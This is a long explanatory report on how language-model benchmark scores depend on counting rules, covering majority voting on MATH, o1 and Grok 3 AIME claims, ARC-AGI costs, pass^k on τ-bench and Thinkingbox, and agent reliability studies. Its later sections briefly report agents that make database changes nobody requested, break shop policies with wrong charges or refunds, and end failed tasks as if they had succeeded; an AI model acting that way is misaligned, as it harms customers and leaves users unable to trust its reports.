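The voting score for a whole benchmark therefore approaches a fixed ceiling, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Developers can raise that ceiling only with a better model or a better way of choosing answers.

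### How much of the surprise came from voting

Minerva's 50.3% exceeded the forecast for June 2022 by 37.6 percentage points. Its single-answer score of 33.6% exceeded the forecast by 20.9 points, so voting accounts for 16.7 points, or 44%, of the gap. Forecasters badly underestimated progress with or without voting. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters and one answer per problem, beat their forecast with 14.1%.

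Voting accounts for more of the surprise under a stricter comparison, which uses pass@1 with sampling as the baseline. If the largest model lost as many points as the mid-sized one when it switched from temperature 0 to sampling, its pass@1 was about 29%, and voting accounts for 57% of the surprise. But the single-answer score at temperature 0 is probably the fairer baseline, since that was the standard way to test a model at the time.

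The choice of rule matters more for the claim that progress on MATH was three years ahead of schedule. Minerva's majority-vote score of 50.3% was almost equal to the 52% that forecasters expected in June 2025, while its single-answer score of 33.6% was only slightly above their forecast for June 2024. Linear interpolation between the yearly forecasts gives a date of August 2024 for the single-answer score and late May 2025 for the majority-vote score. Minerva was therefore a little over two years early with one answer and almost three years early with a vote.

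The rule also changes the comparison with people. The PhD student's 40% lies between Minerva's two scores, so the model beats that student only with 64 attempts per problem. However, the human figure comes from one person's answers to 20 problems, so it could easily be off by ten points or more.

It is still reasonable to count the 50.3% as a real result. Unlike pass@256, majority voting chooses one answer to each problem without using the answer key, so anyone who makes 64 attempts per problem with the same model could get the same accuracy. The forecast question was about the best system, and a better way of using a model is a form of progress that forecasters could have considered. The trend is harder to interpret because the 6.9% of 2021 came without voting, so the rise to 50.3% combines better models with a one-time gain from a new method. Later systems could also use voting, but switching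 to it could not raise the best score a second time.

Timing affected the result even more than voting. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best published score on the due date would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have appeared too optimistic. That would also have been misleading, because better models already existed. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was publicly available, scored 19.1% when the Minerva team tested it.

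### How the reviews treated the vote

Steinhardt's July 2022 review compares 50.3% directly with 12.7% and does not give the single-answer score. In a talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, he again described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

The review considered whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have made them look overconfident. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate prediction without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

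One commenter said that, as far as he remembered, nobody had reported results on MATH with chain-of-thought prompting or self-consistency when the forecasters made their predictions. He argued that with so few methods tried, they should have allowed for a wider range of outcomes. He treated voting as an untested technique that might raise the score, and did not ask whether a score reached by voting should count.

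By the second review, in 2023, voting had become a normal part of the competition. The best accepted score, 69.6%, again came from a majority vote, this time using a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. Steinhardt estimated that using a trained verifier to choose better answers from the same model added about 10 points, but he excluded that higher score because the verifier had learned from data that the rules did not allow. Commenters argued about whether the rules should have allowed a system that reached 84.3% by running code, but they did not dispute the number of attempts.

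Forecasts made after Minerva were much closer. Steinhardt's July 2022 prediction put the eventual 69.6% at the 41st percentile, near the middle of his range. He had explicitly considered possible improvements on majority voting. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus slightly overestimated progress. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records its median forecast for the same date as 76.3%.

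The 2021 forecasts for later years remained far too low. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to predict the best result by the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. Steinhardt's forecasters had expected 52% by mid-2025. They were off by about 43 points, more than twice what voting added to any version of Minerva.

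## OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 3: one exam, several scores

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published three scores for o1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), ranging from 74% to 93%. Strong high-school students in the United States take the AIME as a step toward the national olympiad. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

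### Where "top 500" came from

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's earlier general model, and with o1-preview, an early version of o1 that went on sale the same day:

| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 attempts, one chosen by a learned scorer | not given | not given | 93% |

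The second row uses self-consistency, the voting method behind Minerva's score on MATH. For the third, OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each question and chose which one to submit using a scoring function it had trained to rate answers.

OpenAI opened its announcement by claiming that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on this exam, without saying how many attempts that took. Further down, it tied the claim to the 93% score, an average of 13.9 correct answers out of 15. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 11.1, and OpenAI gave no national rank for that score.

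The claim has some merit as a comparison with students. The scorer had no access to the answer key, and o1 submitted one answer to each question, as a student does. A student may also try several approaches on scrap paper before answering, though not 1,000. But customers could not get this result. The model they could use that day, o1-preview, solved an average of 6.7 of the 15 questions with one attempt at each.

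OpenAI's scorer may have been unusually good. Extra attempts added only about one percentage point with the reward model that Brown and colleagues tested, whereas OpenAI gained ten points over its majority vote of 64 attempts. However, OpenAI changed both the number of attempts and the method of selection, and it did not publish a majority vote over 1,000 attempts. Minerva's voting results levelled off well before 1,000 attempts, which suggests that most of the ten points came from the scorer, but OpenAI's figures are not enough to confirm this.

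### When a vote lowers the score

Voting helped o1 much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A majority vote over 64 answers raised its overall score from 77.3% to 78.0% but lowered its biology score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

In biology, the vote removed slightly more occasional successes than occasional mistakes. The format of the test probably contributed. A wrong answer on the AIME can be any of hundreds of numbers, whereas a GPQA question has only three wrong options, so wrong answers are much more likely to match.

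The drop is too small to mean much. The majority-vote score of 68.4% in biology corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 19, while single attempts averaged about 13.1. The comparison with o1-preview needs the same caution. With one attempt per question, o1 led in biology by 69.2% to 65.9%, but o1-preview led by 73.7% to 68.4% under majority voting, a difference of one question.

### Fifty submissions or 10,000

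OpenAI also took a model related to o1 and trained it further on programming. The model competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students, under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system generated many programs, then used the public test cases, tests written by the model, and a learned scorer to choose 50 to submit.

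It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 points on average, so selection added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold.

The same model therefore scored like an average contestant or a gold medallist, depending on the submission limit. The higher score is close to pass@10,000, except that the olympiad also gives partial credit. With 10,000 submissions, the model can rely on the contest's own marking to find a good program, which no contestant can do. OpenAI claimed only the 49th percentile as its result under competition rules.

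### Four correct answers out of four

In December 2024, OpenAI used a much stricter rule to advertise ChatGPT Pro, a $200 monthly subscription that included "o1 pro mode", a version of o1 that uses more computation on each question. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches o1 and ChatGPT Pro for $200 per month* notes that ordinary o1 was available on the $20 plan, so OpenAI had to show what the extra money bought. It described pro mode's main strength as reliability and measured it with pass^4, which it called "4/4 reliability".

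The gap between o1 and its pro mode was larger when all four attempts had to be right. According to the news report *Higher Reasoning*, o1 solved AIME questions 78% of the time with one attempt and pro mode 86%, a gap of 8 points. With four attempts, o1 was right every time on 67% of the questions and pro mode on 80%, a gap of 13 points. If the test used the same 30 questions as in September, 13 points is about four questions.

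OpenAI repeated the test in June 2025 for o3-pro, the successor to o1 pro mode. *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* (Johnivan, 2025) gives the results for three models. The table below combines some of them with the December scores. The middle column is the single-attempt score raised to the fourth power, which is what pass^4 would be if every question were equally hard for the model.

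| Model and test | One attempt | If all questions were equally hard | Four out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME 2024 | 78% | 37% | 67% |
| o1 pro mode, AIME 2024 | 86% | 55% | 80% |
| o3, AIME 2024 | 90% | 66% | 80% |
| o3-pro, AIME 2024 | 93% | 75% | 90% |
| o1 pro mode, GPQA Diamond | 79% | 39% | 74% |
| o3, GPQA Diamond | 81% | 43% | 67% |

Every measured value is well above the middle column, so the model must have solved most questions either nearly always or nearly never. The beta distribution that Kazdan and colleagues used to predict pass@k gives a rough estimate of how many. When matched to o1's two AIME scores, it puts about 64% of the questions above a 90% success rate and another 10% below a 10% success rate. For pro mode, the two groups together make up about 86% of the questions.

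The table also shows that o3 did slightly better than o1 pro mode on GPQA Diamond with one attempt, but 7 points worse when all four attempts had to be right. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* points out that OpenAI ran o3 at medium effort in this comparison, so the result may not hold for o3 at its highest setting. Still, a customer who chose between these two versions by their single-attempt scores would have picked the less consistent one.

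OpenAI adapted the rule for Codeforces, where contestants may submit more than one program per problem. For each submission, the model generated four programs and OpenAI used the worst. This lowered the rating of o1 pro mode from 1,707 to 1,423 and that of o3-pro from 2,748 to 2,301.

### The Grok 3 chart

The best-known public dispute about counting rules began in February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, then a week old, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Cons@64 means that the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most common answer is the one graded.

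xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high, the best OpenAI model available at the time. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) describes how OpenAI employees objected on X that the chart left out their model's score at cons@64. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

| AIME 2025 | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
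|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | missing from xAI's chart |

With one attempt per question, OpenAI's model scored higher than both Grok models. xAI's lead came from comparing its own majority-vote scores with OpenAI's single-attempt scores. The number of attempts also changed the order of xAI's own models, since Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 with one attempt but lower with 64.

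Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, defended the chart by saying that xAI had only done what OpenAI did in its own charts. Data Phoenix considers this inaccurate. OpenAI had shown that o3-mini-high with a single attempt outperformed the older o1 even when o1 had a majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's comparison gave the extra attempts to the older model, while xAI gave them to the model it was promoting. OpenAI's "top 500" claim would have been a better precedent for Babuschkin, because it relied on 1,000 attempts that the opening of the announcement did not mention.

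xAI did not hide its method. Its announcement named cons@64 beside the 93.3% and also included the single-attempt scores. What readers could not do was compare like with like in the vote column, and that column supplied the headline.

Other people also soon left out the number of attempts when they repeated the results. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news report on the launch, attributes the reasoning models' scores to "a large but unspecified amount of computation", although xAI had specified 64 votes for the AIME. It also says Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini on GPQA by 85% to 80%. A later comparison by Google DeepMind lists Grok 3's GPQA scores as 80.2% with a single attempt and 84.6% with a vote of 64, so nearly all of the apparent lead came from voting.

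Neither side said how much computing power or money its scores took. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thought this was perhaps the most important missing figure for each model's best score. A majority vote over 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much computation as one attempt by the same model. But giving each company's model the same number of attempts would not make the comparison fair either, because one model may write far more tokens per attempt than another, at a different price per token.

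### o3 at 6 and at 1,024 samples

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had published exactly this kind of information two months earlier. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, has to work out the rule behind them, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, the foundation tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles, under its usual rule of two submitted answers per puzzle. OpenAI chose the number of samples, or attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists the results:

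| o3 preview on 100 puzzles | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are based on the later price of o3-pro, because o3 had no public price at the time of the test. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both columns. In the expensive test, the model therefore made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length, and the extra attempts account for the entire gain of 11.8 points. At these prices, each additional puzzle it solved cost about $38,000, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

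Even the score from the cheaper run does not measure what o3 could do with one attempt, because it combines six attempts. ARC Prize did not know how the system turned its samples into an answer. It guessed that a second model guided the search and judged the candidates, but called this speculation.

The foundation used the 75.7% score for its leaderboard because the run that scored 87.5% exceeded the $10,000 limit on total cost. It also required every reported result to include its cost. Both scores apply only to the preview version of o3. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it had just released was a different model.

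### Parallel attempts inside one answer

If xAI had released a product that made all 64 attempts and showed users only the most common answer, that product's pass@1 would have been 93.3%. By mid-2025, several companies were selling similar systems, which explore several solutions to a user's question at once and return a single answer.

Five months after the Grok 3 dispute, xAI released Grok 4 Heavy, priced at $300 a month according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI says it uses "parallel test-time compute" to consider several hypotheses at once. Several agents work on the question independently. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Musk said they then settle on an answer by "comparing notes", not by majority vote. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Grok 4 with tools such as web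 search scored 38.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and that Heavy scored 44.4%.

GPT-5 pro, which OpenAI released in August 2025, also uses parallel computation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) mentions this when it describes the product, but where it reports a record 88.4% on GPQA, it credits "extended reasoning", which a reader could easily take to mean one longer chain of thought.

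OpenAI trained o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails, so a single long run may contain several tries in a row. Later tries can take earlier failures into account, and every try adds to the length of the run. Parallel attempts, by contrast, start separately, and the system then needs some way to choose between them or combine them.

An internal vote would particularly affect tests like 4/4 reliability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it fails. A product that takes a majority vote of nine hidden attempts would be right 90% of the time, and its chance of giving four correct answers in a row would be 66% instead of 24%. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the same vote would lower the product's success rate to 27%. Voting therefore pushes success rates towards 0 or 1, which is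 the pattern in OpenAI's reliability scores. However, OpenAI has not disclosed how o1 pro mode works, and ordinary o1 shows a weaker form of the same pattern, so the scores do not prove that pro mode uses voting.

In its June 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind tried to separate these cases by defining a "single attempt" as one without majority voting or parallel computation, and "multiple attempts" as allowing the system to choose among candidate answers. On the AIME 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 75.5% with a single attempt and 90.0% when Anthropic ran attempts in parallel and used an internal scorer to select among them. Grok 3 came fifth of the six models with a single attempt, but would have ranked first with its score from a majority vote over 64 attempts.

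That definition is hard to apply to Google's own Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems. The version that took part in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad could "simultaneously explore and combine multiple possible solutions" before it answered, according to a Google description quoted by Simon Willison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) labels a newer version's scores pass@1 unless it specifies otherwise, and says that the results on 222 Codeforces problems come from "a single attempt". If the newer version also explores solutions in parallel, "a single attempt" means one request to the product, which would have counted as multiple attempts under the 2025 definition. The same document gives pass@8 scores for all models on a physics benchmark. For Deep Think, that could mean eight requests with several hidden attempts in each.

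The pass@1 of such a product measures how often a user who asks once gets a correct answer. That is the most useful number for a subscriber, who pays for the whole system. It is less useful for tracking progress in the underlying models, because a higher score can come from a better model, more parallel attempts or a better way of choosing among them, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. To compare such a product with an ordinary model, they would need to know at least the total computation or cost per question.

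In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with one attempt and 100% by consensus, which left little room for the scoring method to make a difference. The model could run Python code, which makes the exam easier.

On harder problems, products with parallel reasoning still give different answers from one request to the next. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a test that Google commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, in which Deep Think attempted two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad ten times each. One problem was to find how many tries a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, four times and the wrong answer 2022 four times. On the other problem, it gave the correct value once and the same wrong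 value nine times.

The olympiad requires proofs, and Epoch found no valid proof in any of the 20 responses, so Deep Think scored zero under every rule. If only the final answers counted, it would have solved both problems under pass@10, while a majority vote would have tied on the snail problem and failed the other.

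## τ-bench: every attempt must succeed

τ-bench introduced the practice of scoring an agent by whether it succeeds every time, six months before OpenAI advertised "4/4 reliability" in December 2024. Yao and colleagues at the AI company Sierra built it to test customer-service agents. A shop can't run its agent eight times for each customer and keep the best conversation, so a high pass@8 is of little use. The shop needs to know whether the agent will handle a request correctly for every customer who makes it.

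### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. The model that plays the customer, originally GPT-4, follows instructions that the agent can't see, and it can't see what the agent does in the database.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

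Each set of instructions allows only one correct outcome, so software can compare the final database with the expected one, however the conversation went. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the ones it rarely or never solved. The comparison still misses some mistakes, such as when an agent breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

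Yao and colleagues regard pass@k as a measure of discovery, suited to work such as programming, where unit tests can identify a successful attempt. They proposed pass^k for work that requires consistency. On τ-bench, it measures how well the agent handles the same request when the conversation goes differently.

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models in the original test. On single attempts it solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, an average of 48.2%. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o.

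### Newer models on a similar test

τ-bench has several successors. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds a telecom domain where the customer can use tools too, as in technical support. Li and colleagues followed a similar plan for Thinkingbox, their set of 507 office tasks, and tested it on much newer models. Its tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. The simulated customer often holds back necessary facts until the agent asks for them. The table shows results for seven of the 18 models, with 20 attempts at each task:

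| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All 20 attempts (pass^20) | At least one of 20 (pass@20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 0.8% | 61.5% |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of the 18 models, but its pass^20 is less than a third of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20. It solved 231 tasks in all 20 attempts and 147 in none, so its results varied on only a quarter of the tasks, compared with two-thirds for GPT-5.4.

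The middle column gives the share of tasks that each model solved in all 20 attempts, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. Li and colleagues report higher figures for most models, such as 30.62% for GPT-5.4, because they used the simple formula, which overstates pass^k. They preferred it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so barely separates the weaker models. But their figure for Claude Opus 5 equals its share of perfect tasks, so it seems to be the unbiased estimate. When the unbiased estimate is used for both models, Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 34 points on pass^20, compared with 30 in the published figures.

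Twenty successes in a row don't show that a model never fails at a task, because a model with a true success rate of 86% would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Two years of progress in accuracy and reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton examined whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning.

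The team divided reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when someone rephrases the instructions, a tool fails or a data format changes.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

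The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The team reported safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. For example, recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

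### How much of the gap comes from the metric

The part of the score closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For each task, the team took the share of successful runs, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. (An early preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation.) The next table compares it with pass^5 for a single task:

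| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

An agent that always fails therefore gets the same score as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made the measure independent of accuracy, since a company can plan around an agent that always fails at the same things. But this also means a model's success rate on a task can improve from 10% to 90% without any change in its outcome consistency.

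The Thinkingbox results suggest how large this effect can be. MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts, so its outcome consistency would be at least 99%, the highest of the 18 models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of attempts and solved 25% of tasks every time, compared with 19% and 0.8% for o3-pro. But GPT-5.4's outcome consistency, estimated from the published averages and confidence intervals, would be slightly lower, at about 62% compared with about 65% for o3-pro.

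The formula may also explain two results that surprised the Princeton team. First, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. But a small model that fails many tasks every time will also look consistent. Second, for most models, consistency on GAIA rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, though the team had expected results to vary most on tasks of medium difficulty. The formula would give this pattern if weak models always fail the hardest tasks and strong models always solve the easiest.

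Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so even a rise from 50% to 100% would add less than six points. Another two ninths of the score measure how well agents cope with failing tools and changed data formats, where most models were already close to the maximum. Two more ninths measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters for audits and budgets but not to a customer who only wants the right refund.

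Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability therefore comes from how the team built its score. But some kinds of progress do raise the score. On Thinkingbox, outcome consistency would be about 84% for Claude Opus 5 and 86% for GPT-6 Astra, neither of which was in the Princeton sample. GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.4 on these tasks but far more consistent. These results cover only two models on one benchmark, but they suggest that the slow progress Princeton measured may have since sped up.

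Another limitation of τ-bench is its small number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that repeating each task more often does not remove the uncertainty this causes. If success rates on individual airline requests have a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, roughly as they do on Thinkingbox, the average over 26 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points as an estimate for airline requests in general. Comparisons between models on the same 26 tasks are more precise.

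### 60,000 runs on software issues

Even a study that only reports pass@1 needs repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues did 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard deviation of a single-run score exceeded 1.5 points. If researchers run two systems once each, the difference between the two scores therefore has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points can easily be chance.

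Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that researchers run each task several times and calculate in advance how many runs they need to detect the improvement they expect. They also suggest reporting pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on a system's performance. Researchers can calculate both from the same runs.

In *El Agente Gráfico*, Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 do six university-level chemistry exercises, each at two levels of difficulty and repeated ten times. Its average score on the numerical answers was 98.9%. But a run counted as a success only if every numerical result was right and a second model rated the work above 90%. By that standard, pass@3 was 0.99 and pass^3 was 0.54, both consistent with a success rate of about 81% on every exercise. An average with partial credit can therefore be close to perfect when the chance of three successful runs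 in a row is only slightly above half.

### Choosing k

Yao and colleagues used values of k up to 8, OpenAI used 4 and Li and colleagues used 20. None of them based k on how often people would rely on the agent. An agent with a 99% success rate on every task has a pass^4 of 96%, a pass^20 of 82% and a pass^1,000 of 0.004%. If an agent's success rate is below 100% on every task, its pass^k approaches zero as k grows, so a tester can make it look useless by choosing a large enough k. Brooker made the opposite complaint about pass@k, that it can make a poor system look good.

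Testers can choose k to match the intended use. Suppose a company receives the same request 50 times a day and wants at least an even chance of a day without a mistake. The agent then needs a success rate of 98.6% on that request. If no particular k is appropriate, testers can publish the whole curve, as Yao and colleagues did, so that readers can compare agents at the same k. Testers can also fix the success rate instead of k, as the research organisation METR does when it estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time.

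A similar calculation applies to a single attempt at a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes the task 82% of the time and completes it eight times in a row only 20% of the time. This model is pessimistic, since agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But GPT-4o did worse on the τ-bench shop tasks that required more changes to the database.

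### What pass^k adds to the average

Most customers contact an agent once, with one request, so their chance of a correct result is pass@1. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu call pass@1 a central measure of practical performance. If 1,000 customers each brought a request drawn at random from Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 would fail about 335 of them and GPT-5.4 about 346. The 22-point difference between their pass^20 scores does not affect these totals.

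It does affect which customers the agent fails. Claude Opus 5 handled 241 of the 507 requests correctly every time, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. A company could give those requests to the agent and the rest to its staff, and with Claude Opus 5 it could hand over almost twice as many kinds of request. A high pass^k is valuable to a company that can tell in advance which requests the agent will handle reliably, either from its own tests or from the agent's stated confidence. The Princeton results on GAIA suggest that the company should not rely on stated confidence alone.

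### Failures that are not the agent's fault

A flaw in the test can make a good agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An error that makes a task impossible to pass lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k by the same amount. An error that occurs only occasionally lowers pass^k more than the other two, because pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed.

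The simulated customer is a likely source of such errors. Li and colleagues used two language models to search 15,000 Thinkingbox conversations for replies in which the customer invented an important fact or contradicted earlier information. The models flagged at least one reply in 6% of the conversations. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flagged replies in a sample, so the true share may be nearer 3%. If these errors occurred at random in 3% of attempts and always caused failure, a perfect agent would score 97% on pass@1 but only 54% on pass^20. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because many invented details do no harm and the errors may be concentrated in certain tasks.

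These errors could also affect some models more than others. The checkers flagged 10.4% of the customer's replies to GPT-5.4 but only 1.7% of its replies to Claude Opus 5, so the customer's errors may explain part of the gap between their pass^20 scores. But an agent can provoke such replies by asking for information the customer doesn't have. Yao and colleagues also point out that real customers make mistakes and agents have to cope with them. In their review of 40 failed GPT-4o conversations, they blamed faulty customer instructions for four and the agent for 36.

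### Harmless failures, costly failures and second tries

Pass^k treats all failures alike. On Thinkingbox, an agent fails whether it leaves a support ticket with the wrong status or changes the wrong customer's record. Two agents with the same pass^k could therefore cause very different amounts of harm. The Princeton team addressed this by having a language model look for broken rules in τ-bench conversations and rate how serious each violation was. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare, but a pass^k score would not show this progress separately.

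The score is also too strict when it is easy to try again. Someone who asks an agent to find a document can ask again if it returns the wrong one, and pass@2 might describe that person's experience better than pass^2.

Users can only try again if they notice the failure. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models on Thinkingbox. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes the database and then ended the conversation normally, so the user could easily have believed that the task had succeeded. In 43%, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for.

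Some actions also can't be repeated. The shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect all the items to be exchanged before it makes the exchange. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but GPT-4o exchanged the first straight away, so the customer could no longer exchange the second. Milletarì and Kundu note that repeating a long task can take a lot of time and computation, even where it is allowed.

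How much reliability an agent needs therefore depends on whether a person checks its work. Princeton's *Key Findings* describes moderate reliability as acceptable for coding assistants, because a programmer reviews their output. It calls a 90% success rate unacceptable for customer service and database management without human review if nobody can predict the failures.

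## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

A model that passes more tests than its predecessor may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable on problems the earlier model could sometimes solve. Since 2025, researchers have debated which of these happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In its simplest form, RLVR starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers give the model problems that software can check, such as math questions with known answers or programming tasks with unit tests, and reward it for correct results.

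Most of the evidence comes from pass@k. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even in hundreds of attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the gap between their pass@k scores should close as k grows.

### What the model learns from

The most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times, often eight. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The software turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

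If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) calls this a fundamental failure mode that blocks progress beyond the base model. When a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns mainly from problems it already solves fairly often, so we might expect the training to mostly improve reliability.

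### Base models catch up at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RLVR. The math tests mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The math benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's grade-school problems to AIME 2024, and other tests covered programming and questions about images. Each model typically made 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

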